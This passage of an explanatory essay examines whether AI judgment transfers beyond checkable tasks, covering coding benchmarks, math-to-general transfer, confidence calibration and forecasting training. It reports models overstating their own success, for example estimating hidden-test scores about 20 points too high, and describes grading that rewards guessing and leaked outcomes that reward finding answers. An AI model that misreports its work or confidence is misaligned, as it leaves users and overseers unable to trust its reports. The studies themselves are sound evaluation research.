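More recent models still have trouble with a stricter version of the same test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 difficult tasks and the criteria for judging them. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise gets a weighted score. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The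 scores penalise both wrong behaviour and poor quality, so they do not measure quality separately. A model grades some of the criteria, and Cognition, which made the benchmark, also sells a coding agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition has since replaced these versions on its public leaderboard with version 2.0.

One of the tasks shows how a patch can behave correctly and still fail review. The model had to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently printed only the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changed the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would be saved. Both versions would pass a test that compares what the program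 prints, so training on that test can't teach a model to prefer the better one.

### What acceptance misses

Training models on maintainers' decisions would not fully solve the problem, because a decision to merge is also an imperfect check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 patches delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Agents had included tests with many of these patches, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that anything had improved.

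In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of AI agents' patches for reorganising code. Many merged patches introduced new problems that an automatic code checker could detect, though they often removed old ones too. Maintainers merged some patches without any visible discussion of security, even though the patches had triggered security warnings.

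Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes. The largest group had become irrelevant, for instance because nobody had worked on them for a long time or another patch had solved the problem, and the second largest was poorly implemented. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) similarly found, from 717 patches, that the outcome alone doesn't separate agents' failures from the effects of how a project organises its work.

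A model trained on these decisions would therefore learn partly from accidents of timing. Accidents unrelated to the code add random noise, which mostly slows learning. But if maintainers regularly overlook slow or insecure code, the model would learn that such code is acceptable.

FrontierCode instead suggests turning more of what maintainers want into checks a machine can run. For example, it runs the model's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Another check rejects patches that change unrelated files. If developers used such checks as rewards, training would cover some of the work it now leaves out. A person, or a model with good taste, would still have to judge which version is better in the warnings example.

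### Separate skills in one piece of code

Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise, which is real skill at one task and none at another that looks similar, helps explain why maintainers can reject code that passes tests. Writing code that works and writing code that others can maintain depend on different cues, though they look like one task because both end in the same patch. Tests give feedback only on whether the code works.

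METR's 2025 results fit this explanation. If passing the tests reflected a general ability to program well, the patches that passed should have had fewer faults of every kind. They did have fewer errors in the main function, but they lacked tests, documentation and correct formatting about as often as the patches that failed. This is weak evidence because only four patches passed. The comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used more than 60 patches from each model, also fits the explanation. The two models passed the tests almost equally often but differed in the quality of their code.

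The gap could also arise simply because the models are unfamiliar with the project, since a person new to it would miss some of its conventions too. The FrontierCode tasks come with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and models still fail many of the tasks, so written instructions apparently don't close the gap completely. But none of these studies compared a model trained with maintainers' feedback to an otherwise identical one trained without it. They show that a model can be better at one of the two skills than the other, but not how much of the difference comes from the training feedback.

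Fractionated skill is hard for users to notice. Someone who watches a model fix ten difficult bugs will naturally trust its advice on how to organise the whole program. The advice sounds as confident as the fixes, but tests may have given the model little practice at organising programs. Users can judge more safely by breaking a job into parts and asking what feedback the model could have had on each. In a software project, the parts might be judging whether the program works, how fast it runs, how easy it will be to change, and whether anyone needs it.

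### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

If a model's judgment deserves trust only where training gave it good feedback, training on checkable tasks should improve its work on other tasks only slightly. Researchers can test part of this by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring whether its performance on other tasks changes.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 existing models that were strong at mathematics. Most had not become correspondingly better at other tasks, and some had become worse. The training method best predicted whether a model's gains carried over to other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved on those tasks too, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

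One experiment isolated the effect of the training method by training two copies of the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The other generated its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
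| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Mathematics practice can improve programming and science, but it can also do serious damage when the model learns by copying, as the scores for instructions and made-up statements show. Huan and colleagues found that copying changed the model's word probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the probabilities of words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", and left more of the model's other habits alone.

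They summarise the effect in a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) ÷ (average relative gain on mathematics)

After reinforcement learning, the index for tasks that need little reasoning was 29.3, but nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA. A relative gain is the change divided by the original score, so the rise on CoQA from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. A model that gets only 10% of questions right about a passage it has been given may be failing to put its answers in the expected form, so the gain may have little to do with better judgment.

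Every test in this study also has an answer key, so the results show carry-over from one checkable field to others but give no direct evidence about fields where answers can't be checked.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to that case by including open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, and varied the prompts and the source of the reward independently. The reward came from either a check against known answers or a reward model trained on human preferences. For the last two columns below, a judge model compared each answer with one from another model. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length in AlpacaEval.

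| Practice prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, known answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

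Training a model on maths problems with known answers also greatly improved its conversation. The improvement was 45% as large as the one from training on conversation when measured on AlpacaEval, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. This counts against the strict view that training helps a model only on tasks like the ones it practised.

The carry-over was also limited, even with more training on questions with known answers. General-Reasoner-4B, another model from the same base, was trained on 46 times as many such questions but scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. One would expect this in relation C, where more observations of the same kind don't supply the missing ones.

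Practice on mathematics problems with known answers left the GPQA-Diamond score unchanged, and practice on questions from many subjects lowered it by 4.5 points. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on conversation first and mathematics afterwards, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Practice on checkable tasks can therefore undo some of what a model has learned about other tasks.

Judge models scored the conversations. This method has known weaknesses, and the judges may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower AlpacaEval scores, 21.9 for the conversation-trained model and 8.9 for the mathematics-trained one, but ranked them in the same order. The base model had no conversational training, so part of its large improvement may have come from learning to give a complete answer and stop. A conversation can also be pleasant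 even if the advice in it is unsound. Neither study measured whether mathematics practice improves a model's judgment about strategy or ethics.

### New skill and judgment learned from human text

In the same experiment, training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, although the conversation training used no answer key. The conversation-trained model scored 79.2 on MATH-500 and the mathematics-trained model scored 79.8, and the two were nearly equal on HumanEval. Training on just 1,000 conversation prompts raised the MATH-500 score to 76.4.

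A thousand conversations probably did not teach the model much new mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning, and so rewarded some of it along with good style. Alternatively, the model may have already learned to reason from human text, and both kinds of practice made it use this ability more often. Experiments with random rewards on other Qwen models point towards the second explanation, though memorised answers complicated those results.

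Some of the improvement seems to be more than a change of habits. On problems from the AIME competition, the base model scored 7.7, the conversation-trained model 11.7 and the mathematics-trained model 14.3, so training with known answers helped most on the hardest problems. Yin and colleagues also counted how many AIME problems each model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. If training only makes a model use its existing solutions more often, the base model should catch up when it gets enough attempts, but it did not.

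But 32 attempts may be too few to settle this. If the base model finds a solution in 5% of its attempts, it has an 81% chance of finding it at least once in 32. At a 1% rate, the chance is only 28%. A skill that the base model has but rarely uses could look like a new one.

Whether to trust a model's new skill depends on the grader used in training, while whether to trust judgment it learned from text depends on the feedback the writers received. For example, a maintainer who has watched certain designs cause trouble for ten years has had slow but real feedback, and may explain the lesson in public code reviews that a model can learn from.

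However, the training text includes many others besides these writers. Suppose that 30% of the texts on some question come from experienced writers, who are right 90% of the time, and the rest come from writers who are right 40% of the time. A model that repeats views in proportion to how often they appear will be right 55% of the time. If later training leads it to answer as the experienced writers do, it will be right 90% of the time. Preference training could have this effect, but it could have the opposite effect if raters find the other writers more convincing.

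Writers also leave out what they can't put into words. A model trained on everything written before researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses would have missed some of the nurses' cues. A model therefore most plausibly inherits good judgment from professions whose members get feedback and argue in writing about particular cases. Share tips are a weaker source, despite their volume, because their authors worked in an environment with few valid cues.

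A user can test whether a model has inherited practitioners' judgment by asking about cases where experienced practitioners and the general public disagree. The signs of infection in newborns would have been a good choice because a few are the opposite of those in adults. A model that gives the practitioners' answer on cases that aren't textbook examples has probably learned something from them. If it gives the popular answer, the user shouldn't trust it just because it uses the profession's vocabulary fluently.

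### Whether models lag where feedback is scarce

If models improve mainly on tasks where machines can check their work, they will lag behind on other tasks. METR considered this likely in its 2025 study because developers widely use automatic checks as rewards.

However, coding models have also improved at parts of programming that are hard to verify with tests. The same could happen with strategic thinking, since at least some of it can be checked. Human strategists don't get much clear feedback either, so a model with modest skill might still compare well with them.

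The maintainers' reviews give this argument some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure. Yin and colleagues' results also support it, since practice on tasks with checkable answers improved conversation. But neither finding shows that the improvement came from practice on tests alone. Developers may have trained the newer Claude model directly on quality, using people's preferences or rubrics, in which case that feedback would explain the improvement.

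There is stronger evidence that models are behind on hard-to-verify work than that they are falling further behind. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate appeared in all three projects and was much larger than the statistical error. METR estimated that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but calls this only suggestive. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

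Models can therefore have good judgment on some tasks for which they lacked feedback in training. Skill carries over between fields, and some of a model's judgment probably comes from people who had that feedback. But how much carries over depends on the training method and the task, and training in one field can make a model worse in another. A record of success on checkable tasks is a reason to try a model on neighbouring work, but someone who knows what good work looks like still needs to judge a sample of that work before anyone relies on the model unchecked.

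## Reading the model's own confidence

A model can attach a confidence to each answer, such as "90% sure". If users could rely on that number, they would need to know much less about the model's training. People's confidence is often an unreliable guide to whether they are right. Kahneman and Klein conclude that it often depends on how consistent the evidence is, not on how good it is. For example, five reports that all repeat one rumour can make someone very sure.

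Kahneman met this problem while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After interviews and field tests, he felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein explain that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill.

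Models might do better, because researchers can compare a model's confidence with its results on thousands of questions, and developers can train the model on the difference.

### Measuring calibration

Users can ask a model to state its confidence, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. They can also read the model's token probabilities if they have access to them. Most of the studies below use stated confidence, which is available for any model.

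Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 20 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 25 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 20 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

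(10 × 25 + 6 × 20 + 4 × 10) ÷ 20 = 20.5 percentage points, or 0.205

A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero, but its confidence might still not help anyone decide which answers to check. This model got 12 of the 20 questions right, so it could have reached zero by stating 60% for every answer.

Researchers therefore also measure ranking. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The result here is 60%, where 50% would mean the confidence carries no information.

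The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

An automatic grader typically gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way, so developers who want high scores have a reason to produce models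 that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3), so a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average.

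Pretraining does not reward guessing in this way. A model's pretraining error is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, which pushes it towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were correct. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it became less so after reinforcement learning, which at that time mainly meant preference training.

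A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The GPT-4 charts measure token probabilities, which may differ from the confidence a model states in words.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) change the reward so that the model's stated confidence counts too. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

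y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the chance of being right is 0.3. If the model states a confidence of 0.3, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it states 0.9, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.27.

In general, if p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is:

p² − (q − p)²

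The subtracted term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating and understating confidence both lower the model's score. The term p² grows with p, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The y at the start of the formula keeps the model from benefiting by giving deliberately wrong answers. If the reward were only −(q − y)², a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other ways of scoring confidence reward this strategy even with the y included. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would average −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

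Damani and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the copies on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | Ranking |
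|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

After training that scored only whether answers were right, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers on both kinds of test. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would produce the same figures. Training that also scored the model's confidence almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

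On the other sets, the error was less than half what ordinary training produced, but seven times what it was on the familiar questions. The ranking was only slightly worse, so the model could still separate its better answers from its worse ones, but it was much less accurate about how good they were. Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 in mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere.

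Telling a model to reflect on its uncertainty helped much less. On the familiar questions, it reduced the conventionally trained copy's error from 0.37 to 0.34.

### How current models perform

Newer and larger models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions with four possible answers each. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

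These scores partly reflect accuracy. A model that is always right and always certain gets a perfect Brier score, so a model can rank highly because the questions are easy for it. A harder test is whether the model becomes less confident on questions where it is less accurate.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%.

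| Forecast chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The forecasts were poor as probabilities but somewhat useful for choosing what to try. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Its ranking score was 71%, but with only nine successes, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. The nine successes were also not fully independent, because some of the solved problems shared a method.

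The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because anyone who picks the most promising items from a long list will pick many they have overrated. But Khaitan and colleagues also describe failures that resemble Kahneman's illusion. The model repeatedly reduced a problem to another that looked manageable, then made its forecast as if the reduction were nearly a full proof. Its attempt at the problem with the 90% forecast failed in this way.

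Models can also misjudge their own finished work in a field with good automatic checks. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding models estimate how their programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates correlated only weakly with the results. On one task, two of the models estimated about 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

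Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. A user who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates would have made Opus 5's less accurate by doing the same. The procedure may partly explain the change, because Opus 5 gave its estimates in a separate turn after the work, while the older models gave theirs in the same turn as the work.

A model's average confidence can also match its accuracy without helping readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models simple questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. A model that is nearly always right can look well calibrated, as GPT-5.6 Sol does here, by always stating a high number. On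 harder questions that required facts from several documents, Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez, the sole author, works for a company in the field and acknowledges that some of his conclusions depend on a faulty automatic grader.

### Correcting the number with scored answers

Users can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. In the table of 20 answers, only 70% of those stated with 95% confidence were right, so a user could read a later "95%" as "70%". *BAS* (2026) applied a more careful version of this method to short factual questions. The correction typically reduced the calibration error from 60–90% to a few per cent, and most of the improvement required only fairly small sets of scored answers.

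This correction can't improve the ranking much, because it changes the numbers but keeps their order. How well it works also depends on how closely the scored questions resemble the later ones. A user who fits the correction on contract law questions and then applies it to tax law faces Hogarth's problem again, because the two settings may not match.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two models to correct their stated confidence. They asked each question several times and counted how often the model gave its most common answer. If answers given nine times out of ten turn out to be right 70% of the time, the model learns to state about 70% confidence in them. Like the assessments of Kahneman's officers, a model's answers can be consistent but wrong, and only comparing them with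 known answers corrects for that.

On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The models' calibration also improved, though less, on medical and legal questions that were not in the training data. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement was in how the models reported uncertainty.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on numerical confidence did not reliably improve these choices, or vice versa, but training on both tasks together helped more broadly. Confidence therefore seems to be fractionated, much like expertise, and a model that states good percentages may still be poor at choosing which cases to send to a person.

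### Questions that nobody can score

Every measure of calibration compares confidence with a result. Without a right answer, a developer can neither calculate the calibration error nor use it as a reward. Many questions of ethics and strategy never get a result, though forecasts eventually do.

A model's confidence on those questions depends on transfer from questions that someone could score. The evidence for such transfer is encouraging but indirect. Damani and colleagues more than halved the error on unfamiliar kinds of question, and Steyvers and colleagues found some improvement in medicine and law. But both groups tested on questions with answer keys, which they needed to measure any improvement. Moving to questions without a key is probably a bigger change than moving from mathematics to trivia.

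The formula would work with people's approval in place of a right answer, but the confidence would then predict approval rather than correctness. The readers in the earlier example approve 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so a model that is right half the time would learn to state an average confidence of 72.5%.

A user can check a model's confidence for consistency without knowing the right answer. If only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. For example, a user could ask a model several times whether a company should expand this year or wait. If it recommends expanding with 80% confidence in some runs and waiting with 70% confidence in others, at least one of those numbers is too high. Damani and colleagues found that outside the training domain the totals often exceeded 100%, even for the model trained with the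 new reward, though by less than after ordinary training. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the confidence is accurate, because 60% and 40% add up to 100% even if the true chances are 40% and 60%.

### Recognising unfamiliar cases

Klein considers noticing that a situation is abnormal a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, sense that a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein say these physicians are noticing something odd about the patient rather than judging their own intuition, which even experts do poorly. They add that people usually know the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. A structural engineer, for instance, will refer a question about chemicals to a chemical engineer.

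Language models have internal signals that could serve the same purpose. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 open models with the names of real and invented Polish people, places and other things. In all four model families, a probe (a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity) could separate the real names from the invented ones before the model had written anything.

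Only one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer without special prompting. Brzezinka could control its refusals by strengthening or weakening the familiarity signal. One change raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and the opposite change cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. The other models also had the signal, but it did not lead them to decline.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is nearly unrelated to it. Stated confidence became considerably more accurate when it was adjusted to match this internal signal. So models may have the inner marker of correctness that Kahneman and Klein think people lack, although researchers still need scored answers to find it and check that it works.

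A model can also be familiar with a name but unreliable on the facts about it, as *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) points out. In its tests on a Polish model, internal activity separated well-known names from obscure real ones almost perfectly, but a model can recognise a famous athlete and still give the wrong year of birth.

An unfamiliar name is easy to recognize as unfamiliar. It is harder to notice when a situation looks familiar but has changed in an important way. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. The fire may have looked like others they had fought, but their experience had not taught them how a building with that damage would behave.

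*ConfidenceBench* suggests that models have the same difficulty. Some of its questions could be answered only by someone who was present, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model, gave low confidence ratings on these. But it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on the exact wording of well-known books, where the questions look answerable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a benchmark of unanswerable questions, where training models to reason made some of them worse at declining to answer.

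Users can test whether a model's confidence is a useful guide even in fields without answer keys. They can make a second version of 20 real cases, such as requests for advice on a business plan, with an essential fact removed or a contradiction added. Because they know which versions are damaged, they can check whether the model flags the problem or states lower confidence. If its confidence stays the same, it doesn't help users decide which cases need a person's attention. If its confidence falls, the model has detected the kinds of fault the users added, but it may still miss faults the users would not have noticed themselves.

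## Forecasting, where outcomes arrive late

A forecast eventually gets a clear result, unlike most ethical or strategic advice. But the result may take months or years, and it may depend heavily on chance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert judgment under these conditions by collecting experts' long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events. After some fifteen years, highly educated specialists had done no better than untrained newspaper readers.

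Kahneman and Klein conclude from this result that such forecasting is impossible. They argue that large-scale history is too complex to forecast, and support this with a thought experiment. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could have been female. The twentieth century would then have gone very differently, but nobody could have known how.

The experts' failure does not prove that the task is impossible, since baseball scouts also failed in a field with good cues. The thought experiment is a stronger argument, but it concerns the course of a century and has little bearing on whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month.

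### Skill at shorter range

Forecasting tournaments ask many precise questions with deadlines, usually within months, and score every answer. People who consistently do well in them are known as superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So people can learn to forecast at this range, some much better than others.

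Knowledge of the subject seems to improve forecasts less than one might expect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

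### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Researchers also use it to score a model's confidence. Suppose three people forecast whether a regulator will approve a product by June, and the true chance is 70%.

| Forecast | Score if approved | Score if not | Average score |
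|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The accurate forecast has the best average score, but it still averages 0.21 because the event is uncertain. The overconfident forecast does no better on average than a constant forecast of 50%. But on a single question like this one, it has a 70% chance of beating the accurate forecast.

The accurate forecaster's average lead of 0.04 would reach twice its standard error after about 84 independent questions of this kind. A person who makes one such forecast a month would need seven years.

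### Practising on questions that have already resolved

Models can get through those questions much faster. The team that trained the forecasting model *OpenForecaster* notes that waiting for real events would delay feedback by at least weeks. But a language model knows only about events up to the date its training text ends, so it can forecast later events whose outcomes people already know.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this gap to train a model with 14 billion parameters:

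1. They collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance.
2. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close.
3. They searched for news headlines from before that date and put them in the prompt.
4. The model reasoned about the question and gave a probability. Its reward was the Brier score with a minus sign, so a forecast of 70% for an event that happened earned −0.09.
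5. The training program adjusted the weights and went on to the next question in order of date. The model saw each question only once, because on a second pass it would have learned the outcomes themselves.

Training runs took about three days, including one that added 100,000 questions a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. Getting the same practice in real time would have taken months or years.

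The details of the training method matter more here than in mathematics. A standard version of the method subtracts the average score and then divides by how much the scores vary. The division shrinks the rare, large penalties that should teach a model to be cautious. With this version, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish.

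Another way to reduce the noise is to replace the outcome with the market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats the price as the true probability for 512 heavily traded questions. If the price is 70 cents, a model gets the most reward for saying 70%, whatever happens later. But this also rewards a model for copying the crowd's mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, describes a related experiment. A prompt tuned to match the crowd's forecasts did worse than the original prompt in a live tournament, scoring 2.76 points per question instead of 4.71.

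*FutureWorld* (2026) keeps the delay between forecast and outcome. Its system generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and fills in the rewards once the events resolve. No article about the outcome exists when the model makes its forecast, so none can reveal the answer.

### How practice on the past can mislead

When the outcome is already known, it can leak into the material a model reads, for example through a news page with the wrong date or an old article that was later updated. Even a small leak can look like a gain in skill. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 on the test questions that Turtel and colleagues used. If it had found the answers to 6% of them and forecast those perfectly, its score would have improved to about 0.190, the same as their best trained model.

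Leaks do more harm in training, because the model is rewarded for finding the answer in later text. That habit is useless for a real forecast, because no such text exists yet. Developers restrict what the model can read to prevent this. The search tool in *AlphaBet* (2026) blocks articles published after the forecast date, and *Curating the Future* uses a stored collection of news instead of the live web.

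*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) combined three filters: a list of banned sites, a check of dates, and a second model that judged whether each search result revealed the outcome. Strict filters can leave a model with outdated information. In one example, the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filters rejected two pages it tried to open, and its second search returned a single result, from August 2024. The model then reasoned as if the 2024 election had not yet happened. It forecast 20% and the question resolved as "no", so it got a good score of 0.04 despite its badly outdated reasoning.

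A model may also remember an outcome from its training text, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the answer.

Even without leaks, the resolved questions may be a misleading sample. Suppose that in 2026 a developer collects questions such as "Will this minister resign before 2030?" Only the questions where the minister resigned have resolved, so a model trained on them would learn that ministers always resign. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, but they describe no such rule for the training questions. Question quality also matters. In *Curating the Future*, training on questions generated from the news made models worse until the researchers selected the questions carefully.

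The number of questions can also exaggerate how much a model has learned, because many questions depend on the same events. A single election may settle dozens of them. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent questions as:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the size of each related group and r is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 questions in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the result is about 150. This problem is hard to avoid with new models. Afifi and colleagues used only questions from after their base model's release, so the model could not remember the answers, but this confined training to a short period. About a third of their questions concerned cryptocurrency or finance, where one market swing can decide many outcomes.

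### What the training achieved

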